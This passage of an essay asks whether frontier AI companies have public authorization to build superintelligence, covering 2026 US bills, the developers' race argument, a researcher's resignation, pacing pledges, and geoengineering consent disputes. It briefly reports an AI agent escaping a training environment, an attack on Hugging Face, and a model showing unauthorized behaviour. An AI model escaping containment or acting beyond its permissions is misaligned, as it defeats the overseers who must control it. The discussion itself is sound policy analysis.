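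Companies have a practical reason not to jump straight to level 5. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a process with ill-informed or unrepresentative participants can bind a company to a bad decision. That is a fair reason to be cautious about a single panel, but it doesn't support leaving the decision with the executives, who are unrepresentative too.

### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

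In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the call doesn't respond to any real demand for legitimation, and that broader participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. Participation also takes time and other resources. A retired lawyer can spare an evening to deliberate about chatbots more easily than a nurse with two jobs can, so the process can create injustices of its own. He adds that participants may overlook important moral problems, and that broad participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. If a court uses biased software to set bail, for example, defendants need the court to treat them fairly more than they need a say in the software's design.

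Most of this argument is persuasive for company-run panels. The claim that there is nothing to legitimate is much weaker for frontier AI, because a decision that may kill people who had no part in it needs some kind of authority. Whether participation is redundant depends on whether existing institutions are doing their job.

Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions. He does not conclude that companies should decide. He, Lazar and Pascal disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because all three would rather rely on accountable public bodies than on a company's own requests for public input. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments move slowly and can't reach beyond their borders, so democratic processes inside companies are needed as well.

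### Attempts to get an answer from the public

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would apply even if the first had been met, so the signatories accept that people might be entitled to refuse even a safe superintelligence.

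The statement doesn't specify whose buy-in is needed or how to measure it. Buy-in is also weaker than authorization, because people can be enthusiastic about a project without having decided anything, and their enthusiasm can fade before the next model is trained. Rost counts more than 133,000 signatories, roughly one person in 60,000 worldwide. The signatories are self-selected, as the developers are, although they are asking for a decision rather than making one.

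On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would settle the question by law, banning artificial superintelligence. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty." Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place.

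The bill's definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might argue that the best models already qualify, so voters who favoured a ban on superintelligence could get a ban on much more. The bill's ban is also permanent, unlike the one in the 2025 statement. People who later wanted superintelligence would have to persuade Congress to repeal it, which is at least a democratic route.

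Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI without banning it. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Condition for releasing a model | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government may block a dangerous model | Independent organisations |
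| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, with a power to block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to authorization in the ordinary sense, because an official would have to approve each model and could answer for the decision afterwards. But it would license models one at a time, so an agency could approve a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, without Congress ever voting on whether the country wants superintelligence. The SAFE AI draft comes closer to addressing Lazar and Pascal's question, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automating that research. The draft's weakness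 is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

A licence is also worth little if the agency can't examine what it approves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, critiques OpenAI's proposed federal framework on this point. It argues that the framework's checks would bind developers only as far as the government's testing office had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

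The office would also have to publish its reasons. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained in a letter to the Trump administration that its voluntary review of new models used opaque standards for judging national security risks (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). An elected government may have the authority to clear a model on unpublished grounds, but doing so gives the people at risk no reasons they can examine.

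Developers also help write the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise it after the criticism. Companies are entitled to lobby, and legislators need their expertise. But if Congress passed a developer's own draft with few changes, the public would have about as little control as it has in the consultation exercises, and for the same reason.

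### When the law is silent

In the meantime, a developer can say it is breaking no law. In a free country people may do what the law doesn't forbid, and a company that had to wait for Congress to approve each new product would rarely sell anything.

That establishes a legal permission. Treating it as democratic authorization assumes that the legislature considered the risk and chose to allow it. Silence sometimes means agreement. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces a new time for a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they knew a decision was being made and could easily have objected.

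Congress has not been silent in this way. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A bill can stall because members oppose it, but also because leaders won't schedule a vote or the calendar is full. Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, called the inaction a failure in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) and compared it with Congress's record on social media.

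Developers can't easily treat the silence as approval, because many of them have asked for it to end. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Someone who asks for a rule and carries on without one may have an excuse, but can't claim public approval.

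### Whether one country can authorize a global risk

Democratic authority is supposed to rest on giving an equal say to everyone a decision binds or endangers. Even a perfect American law would fail to do this, as would the vote Häggström proposed, because most of the people at risk live outside the United States.

Countries license dangerous facilities near their borders, such as nuclear power stations, without asking the neighbours to vote, but the licence doesn't settle what they owe those neighbours. When fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farmland in Washington State, an arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious harm of this kind in another. Canada had allowed the smelter to operate, and still had to pay. Payment afterwards cannot remedy extinction, so permission from the people at risk would have to come beforehand.

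A national legislature has a much better claim to refuse a risk than to accept one on behalf of people abroad. An American ban might delay medicines for them but, as with the woman who has Alzheimer's disease, it would not create a new danger. If America granted a licence, it would be deciding for everybody to face a chance of extinction.

Other governments have some influence. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, so Europeans have a say over what companies sell to them, but a company in California can train a model without selling it in Europe. Sanders has said that "people throughout the world must determine that future" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), and the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements. The prospects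 for such agreements were poor when Sanders announced the bill. Days earlier, all the members of the G20 had endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators for AI, as Forkast reported.

A treaty would have its own problems. Many of the governments signing it would not be democratic, and a unanimity rule would let any one of them block it. But it would still give more of the people at risk a say. If Malawi's elected government signed, the farmer there would have an indirect say, whereas a licence from the US Commerce Department would give the farmer none.

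## The developers' own case: someone will build it, so careful builders should

Frontier developers defend their work mainly by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI whatever they do, and that everyone is safer if careful people are among the builders. They seldom claim that the public has authorized that work.

### The argument in the companies' words

Anthropic has made this case most openly. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, it described its decision to develop a technology it considers dangerous as a "calculated bet". It argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to less careful ones. It also conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

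Dario Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the founders expected the total danger from AI to be lower with the company in the industry than without it. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build, and so rejects the picture of them rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that refusing to build would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

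In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge itself to influence how artificial general intelligence affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Its recent statements put more weight on benefits and safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while asking for limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, describes layers of protection from training to release, which are the company's evidence that it is a careful builder.

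The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. A careful company at or near the front makes the total risk lower than it would otherwise be.
3. The company has to build frontier models itself to have that effect.

The argument also depends on the moral assumption, which the companies rarely state, that lowering the total risk is enough to permit an act that itself endangers other people.

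### Whether it is coming anyway

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that nobody could stop the technology or even slow it substantially. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. OpenAI similarly expects models from around the world, including ones that anybody can download, to approach today's frontier.

Both are probably right about the long run, but a leading company can change when the technology is built. Nick Bostrom's calculations show why the timing matters. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, five more years would cut a 20% risk to about 12%. The prediction about copying also concerns developers who follow the frontier, so it gives little indication of how fast the frontier would move if the leaders slowed down.

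China is the usual reason for thinking that they can't. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, but it also says they have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at about tenfold and estimates that the safety measures now under discussion would cost 1% or 2%. A 2% loss would reduce a tenfold lead to 9.8 to one.

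That estimate covers measures such as testing, not a halt. If American companies added no computing power while China doubled its own every year, China would catch up in a little over three years. Fear of China is therefore a fair objection to a long, one-sided halt, but a weak one to a delay of a few months or to the mutual pause that most advocates of a pause want.

By September Amodei's position had moved, and he was writing that companies must slow down and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He still calls stopping or pausing infeasible. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also accepts that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If so, the companies partly control when powerful AI arrives and cannot treat its timing as fixed.

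### Who measures a company's effect on the race

Amodei calls the mechanism behind the second premise a "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, and researchers choose that company over its rivals for this reason. Amodei asks new recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

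This is plausible, and it doesn't require rivals to have good motives. But the mechanism works best for the company in front, and Amodei acknowledges that being in front "also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic lowers the risk depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 12% without the company. Its safety methods spread to other companies and lower the chance by three percentage points, but its competition makes those companies hurry, which raises the chance by one point. The total is then 10%. If the hurry instead adds four points, the total is 13%, and the company has made the world more dangerous even though its own models are the safest on the market.

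These numbers are invented, but no company has published better ones, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never been founded. Amodei thinks Anthropic's track record vindicates the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is some evidence of good motives, but not of how much sooner OpenAI or Google released a model because Claude was ahead.

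Outsiders could learn more than they now know by checking which practices rivals copied and when, and whether rivals brought their own launches forward after each of Anthropic's. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's. They can verify how the company behaves, but estimating its effect on the race would take someone with a view of the whole industry. At present the company itself is the main judge of that effect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was also winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

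Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, objects that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the danger would still be unacceptable even if every company adopted them. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence supports his objection.

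The history of the industry gives another reason for doubt. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, intending to be more careful. Each group had a case for thinking it would do better than the incumbents, and the result was more companies at the frontier.

More than one company could be right to make this argument, since each needs only to improve on what would have happened without it, even if it isn't the most careful. But almost any competitor can make the argument sincerely. A developer in Beijing could say that careful Chinese engineers are better than reckless American ones. Someone in Malawi who hears the same defence from five companies can't tell from it which of them, if any, should be building AI.

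### How close to the frontier a careful company must be

Safety researchers need capable models to study. *The Checklist*, a strategy essay written from inside Anthropic, says that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively.

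This is a good reason for safety researchers to have had access to better models than those of 2023. It is a weaker reason to build the next ones. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and if he is right, researchers have years of work to do on the models that already exist.

Access to a model also does not require owning it. Embedded evaluators examine models they did not build, and a government could require every developer to admit them. The race to the top does not require first place either. Amodei says in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to pursue it from second place.

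A careful company therefore has a case for staying close to the leaders. The premise gives it very little reason to overtake them, and does not justify releasing the most capable model in the world. The company can reply that customers and researchers go to the leader, so a company that aims for second place may soon fall far behind. That is a real commercial difficulty, but every rival faces it too.

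### The excuse that others would do it

If all three premises hold, the developers' position closely resembles a case the philosopher Bernard Williams described in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He strongly opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will advance the work faster.

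A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this overlooks George's special responsibility for what he does himself, which remains even if someone else would do the job in his place.

Even a reader who thinks George should accept the job may hesitate to accept the same reasoning from a frontier developer. George fills a vacancy that somebody else would have filled, whereas a new company adds another laboratory. George can also work slowly, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to move roughly as fast as its least patient competitor.

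Rivals do affect what the company's decision changes. In an earlier example, one company's withdrawal lowered the risk of extinction only from 10% to 9.9%, and on the expected-benefit view this small difference is all that counts. If the company's presence lowers the risk, on that view it should stay.

On other views, an act still needs defending when someone else would have done it anyway. A thief who takes an unlocked car cannot excuse the theft by pointing out that another thief was about to take it. Similarly, if a company's model helps somebody release a pathogen, the victims' families can blame that company, even if another company's model would have given the same help a month later.

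In a theory of rights, the developers' one possible defense is Klaus Steigleder's exception for practices that prevent greater dangers. A developer that lowered the total risk might qualify, but it would first have to show that no safer route was available. The most obvious safer route is an agreement among the companies to slow down.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, whose post prompted Hubinger's estimate, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 because he no longer accepted this reasoning. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he left two months before he would have owned any of his shares there. He still held shares in OpenAI. Two days after he left, his post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

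Coxon charged that neither company was acting responsibly. At OpenAI, he wrote, people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible, Nolan reported. He also accused executives of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while voicing much greater fears in private.

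According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would, since people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought the company's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped it justify pressing on.

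His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct, especially since he stayed so briefly, but it is better evidence of how the argument works inside a company. If staff believe that every rival is worse, they can justify developing AI at almost any speed, and the less they trust their rivals, the faster they may go.

Several colleagues agreed with him in public. Hubinger called him correct but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, described the account as "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Marks said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less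 responsible companies.

The official argument omits the developers' commercial incentives. An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. But if a company would keep building for the money anyway, outsiders have less reason to expect it to stop when one of the argument's premises turns out to be false.

City AM quoted an Anthropic spokesperson's response in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. They pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on when to strengthen safeguards or slow down. They also said Anthropic would welcome a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. The response argues that Anthropic is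 careful but doesn't answer Coxon's question of whether a careful company should be in the race at all.

In his first essay on pacing, published a few days later, Amodei conceded much more, writing that the whole industry had to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to only one without waiting for others, which was to admit the embedded evaluators.

### What the companies have been willing to stop

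The first version of the policy that Anthropic's spokesperson cited, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, seven months before the spokesperson cited the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone.

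The change follows from the race argument. If a careful company reduces the risk by staying at the front, keeping a promise to drop out would increase it. But the change also removes the protection that the original promise gave the public, because a company that will stop only if its rivals do can be as worried as Hubinger and still continue.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The Decoder pointed out that they wanted the ability to slow development but did not ask anyone to use it yet. They also said that every company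 and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed. Some of what the companies say fits another problem from game theory, the stag hunt, in which each side would prefer slowing down together to winning alone. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for one company.

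| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival slows. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is worth 1 + 2*q* on average and racing 2 + 2*q*, so racing is always better. In the stag hunt, slowing is worth 1 + 3*q* on average and racing 2 + *q*, so the company should slow if *q* is above one half.

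If the companies are in a stag hunt, they mostly need a way to check on one another, and embedded evaluators would help a great deal. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would break an agreement whenever it could get away with it, so somebody would have to punish cheating. With trillions of dollars at stake, it would be unwise to assume they are in a stag hunt.

Companies can still take some precautions alone. On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a launch when a model fails the company's own tests, but it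 is weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop building models, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. That is a more significant step, because a powerful model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. But in late August, a month after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

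On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that no particular incident had forced the delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

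Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, citing Reuters. The gap gives a rough idea of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay much of a sacrifice.

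The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

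They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Constantin reported that Pachocki had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's scores. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This condition is sensible, but without an outside checker each company would judge its own monitoring. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI has kept to the limit until it has a number.

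The lack of an agreement is not entirely the companies' fault. Competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A company that wants to be believed can still say which agreement it would sign, and lobby for it as hard as it lobbies for anything else.

If such an agreement were reached and rivals kept to it, the race argument would give no company a reason to continue. OpenAI accepted this in one case when it promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Amodei, by contrast, says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because people would lose the benefits of AI. This is the expected-benefit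 argument again, and a company that relies on it has to justify the risk whatever its rivals do.

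## What happened when geoengineering researchers sought public agreement

No frontier developer has asked the public whether it may build superintelligence, so nobody knows how people would respond. Climate scientists have come closer to seeking such permission for solar geoengineering, which covers proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the stratosphere.

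Like frontier AI, this technology would let a few people change the lives of everyone else. By some estimates it is so cheap that one country, or even one rich person, might deploy it alone, and nobody could opt out of the resulting climate. Cooling the planet would spare many people dangerous heat, but the particles could also disrupt the rainfall that farmers depend on, and temperatures would rise fast if the spraying stopped suddenly.

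Geoengineering and frontier AI carry different risks at the research stage. A small outdoor trial, such as pumping water up to a balloon, has no effect on the climate and puts almost nobody in danger, but a newly trained model may be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Geoengineering researchers therefore had much less to justify than frontier developers do, and they still had trouble getting public agreement.

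### The Oxford Principles

In 2009, a group of British academics sent a parliamentary committee five principles for governing geoengineering. The committee and the government endorsed them. *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) explains what the principles were meant to do. They call for regulating geoengineering as a public good, letting the public take part in decisions, disclosing research plans and all results, having independent bodies assess the impacts, and setting up governance before anyone deploys the technology.

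Under the principle on participation, researchers should, wherever possible, have to "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people their work affects. People who are notified can complain, and those who are consulted can try to change the researchers' minds, but only those whose consent is required can stop the research. The word "ideally" allows researchers to consult people without obtaining their consent.

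Who is affected depends on the technique. Storing carbon dioxide underground within one country would probably need only national or local agreement, while putting particles in the stratosphere would probably need global agreement. Rayner and colleagues do not say whether any group should be able to veto a field test. They think this cannot and should not be settled in advance, because societies differ over what counts as consent. Some infer it from what people do in the marketplace, some expect an explicit yes, and others defer to an authority they already accept. This flexibility probably helped the principles win support, but it leaves open whether a group that objects should be able to stop a test.

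The principles are firmer about timing. Rayner and colleagues want research to pass through "stage-gates" as it moves from computer models to outdoor trials. At each one, an independent reviewer could withhold approval until the researchers had shown how they would follow the principles. If a trial might affect several countries, the reviewers should include representatives from all of them. Review should start early because a technology is easiest to change when people know least about how it will turn out. By the time they know more, money and careers may depend on it.

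### From a patient's consent to a legitimate institution

In 2009, the philosopher David Morrow and the climate scientists Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer drew on medicine to propose that scientists must get the global public's consent before testing geoengineering in the real world, much as doctors need the consent of people in a drug trial. They allowed governments to consent on their citizens' behalf, a weaker requirement than consent from each individual.

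*Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, published in 2013, argues that informed consent is the wrong model for experiments large enough to alter the climate. It compares such an experiment with a trial of an antidepressant. A patient can decline to join the drug trial and face none of its risks, even if others join. But nobody can take part in a climate experiment unless everybody does, which makes it more like adding fluoride to drinking water. Requiring everyone's informed consent would therefore rule out such experiments, just as it would rule out frontier AI.

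Morrow and colleagues point out that people rarely demand unanimity for collective decisions, such as changing tax rates or protecting endangered species. They argue that legitimacy plays the role in politics that consent plays in individual decisions. C2G's *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?* similarly argues that no political process can both bind people and let them opt out.

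This is a good answer where people already share a government. The world has no shared government, so Morrow and colleagues use a standard from the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane to describe the institution it would need. Democratic states would have to keep consenting to it. Morrow and colleagues would also want the agreement of large undemocratic states such as China, because so many people live in them. The institution would have to respect human rights, keep to its stated mission and do more good than any feasible alternative.

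It would also have to explain itself in terms outsiders could understand, and give them ways to challenge and penalise it. Even if every government had voted to put benevolent experts in charge, the experts would lack legitimacy if the public could not effectively monitor them. A frontier developer would fail this demanding standard however good its intentions were.

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong thinks Morrow and colleagues' 2013 position still relies on consent, though implied or hypothetical. *Legitimacy and Non-Domination in Solar Radiation Management Research* would add a concern for domination and global inequality. Morrow and colleagues wrote only about large experiments and set aside small field tests. Researchers went on to propose small tests, so the practical disputes began over experiments the theory did not cover.

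### A hose, a balloon and a patent

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned one of the first outdoor geoengineering experiments. Its engineers wanted to hang a hose from a helium balloon one kilometre up, pump fresh water through it, and watch how the hose moved in the wind. A full-scale version would be 20 kilometres long and would spray particles.

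The public research councils paying for SPICE held back the money for the trial until the team had met five conditions. One was to find out what the public and interested organisations thought. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which members of the public spent a day and a half learning about geoengineering and discussing it. Few had heard of it before. Almost all of them were willing to let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with actually using particles to cool the planet.

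The organisations were warier. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) describes 29 interviews with campaigners, scientists and others, and a workshop for 15 people. The participants largely agreed that the trial posed no direct environmental risk but was still contentious. "The purpose was the problem," one of them said. A safety assessment could not end the argument, because the critics had never said that the hose was dangerous. The interviewers had looked for critical but constructive people, so these views do not represent the wider public.

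The team had also announced a date for the trial before meeting the councils' conditions. The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), a blog by someone who went through the process, reports that a review in Nature called this a mistake. An early announcement makes consultation look like a formality, even if the funder is prepared to say no.

The councils postponed the trial, and the team cancelled it in 2012. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the project's leader, Matthew Watson, gave two reasons: there were no internationally agreed rules for this kind of research, and two team members had been involved in a patent application for the hose system before the project began. Hugh Hunt, one of those two members, gave a more practical reason in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, saying that the team had "had enough of waiting" for the funder's approval.

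Only the funder and the team could have stopped SPICE. Neither the members of the public who supported the trial nor the campaigners who opposed it had a vote. The patent did at least as much damage as any objection to the experiment. Nobody accused the team of wrongdoing, but discovering a financial interest halfway through a consultation makes everything else the researchers say harder to trust.

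### Harvard's balloon and the Saami Council

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was meant to release particles in the stratosphere and measure how they behaved. In 2019, Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on whether and how the experiment should proceed. The researchers planned to begin in June 2021 with a flight near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, that would test the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles. The researchers and the committee intended to consult the public once the releases began, according to *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*.

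Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people who live across the far north of Scandinavia, Finland and western Russia, many of whom herd reindeer. Nobody from Harvard had contacted the Saami Council, which represents the Saami internationally, when it heard about the flight in February 2021. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), the council heard from two campaigning organisations, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group.

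On 24 February, the council demanded that the flight be cancelled. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, it complained that neither the Saami nor Swedish society at large had been consulted, and that almost everyone on Harvard's committee was from the United States. It also wanted full global consensus before any research of this kind.

The Saami Council had no formal power to ground the balloon, but the Swedish Space Corporation, which ran the launch site, did. At the end of March, the corporation and Harvard jointly decided not to fly that year, according to the council's *Petition*. By June, more than 30 Indigenous organisations from around the world had signed another letter asking Harvard to abandon the project.

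Talking to the council earlier might not have persuaded it. Its vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, said the members had reacted "instinctively" because solar geoengineering went against their view of how people should live with nature. But Indigenous groups do not always refuse. *Dimming the midnight sun?* contrasts SCoPEx with a cloud-brightening experiment at the Great Barrier Reef, where Australian researchers asked the local Indigenous organisation first. The organisation agreed, and one of its observers took part.

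Approval can also be misleading. A company put iron in the sea off the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii with the approval of one of the two Haida band councils. Many Haida people rejected the project and felt that the council had not spoken for them. Anyone seeking a community's consent has to find out who is entitled to give it, which takes time and local knowledge.

The SCoPEx team suspended work in August 2023, and its leader gave up the experiment in March 2024, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*. The public consultation never took place. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the advisory committee for a time, writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that Harvard set up the committee years after the project was conceived, so outsiders saw it as an afterthought or, worse, as a way to justify the experiment.

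In its closing statement (2024), the committee recommended a thorough discussion with local people before any balloon flight, with or without particles. In its guidelines, it also told researchers not to presume what a community will worry about, according to a profile of Sikina Jinnah, another of the committee's chairs (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). One of the lead researchers drew a different lesson from Sweden, saying that if they did this again, "we won't be open in the same way".

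### A city that owned the pier

On 2 April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying tiny particles of sea salt across the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier, now a museum, in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They were testing a sprayer that might one day help brighten clouds over the ocean so that the clouds reflect more sunlight.

In *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024), Alameda complained that neither the city nor the public had received notice before the project began. CBS News' *Alameda nixes climate geoengineering experiment to test technology* reports that officials halted the spraying after reading about it in the news. The city then commissioned its own experts, who found little or no risk, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*.

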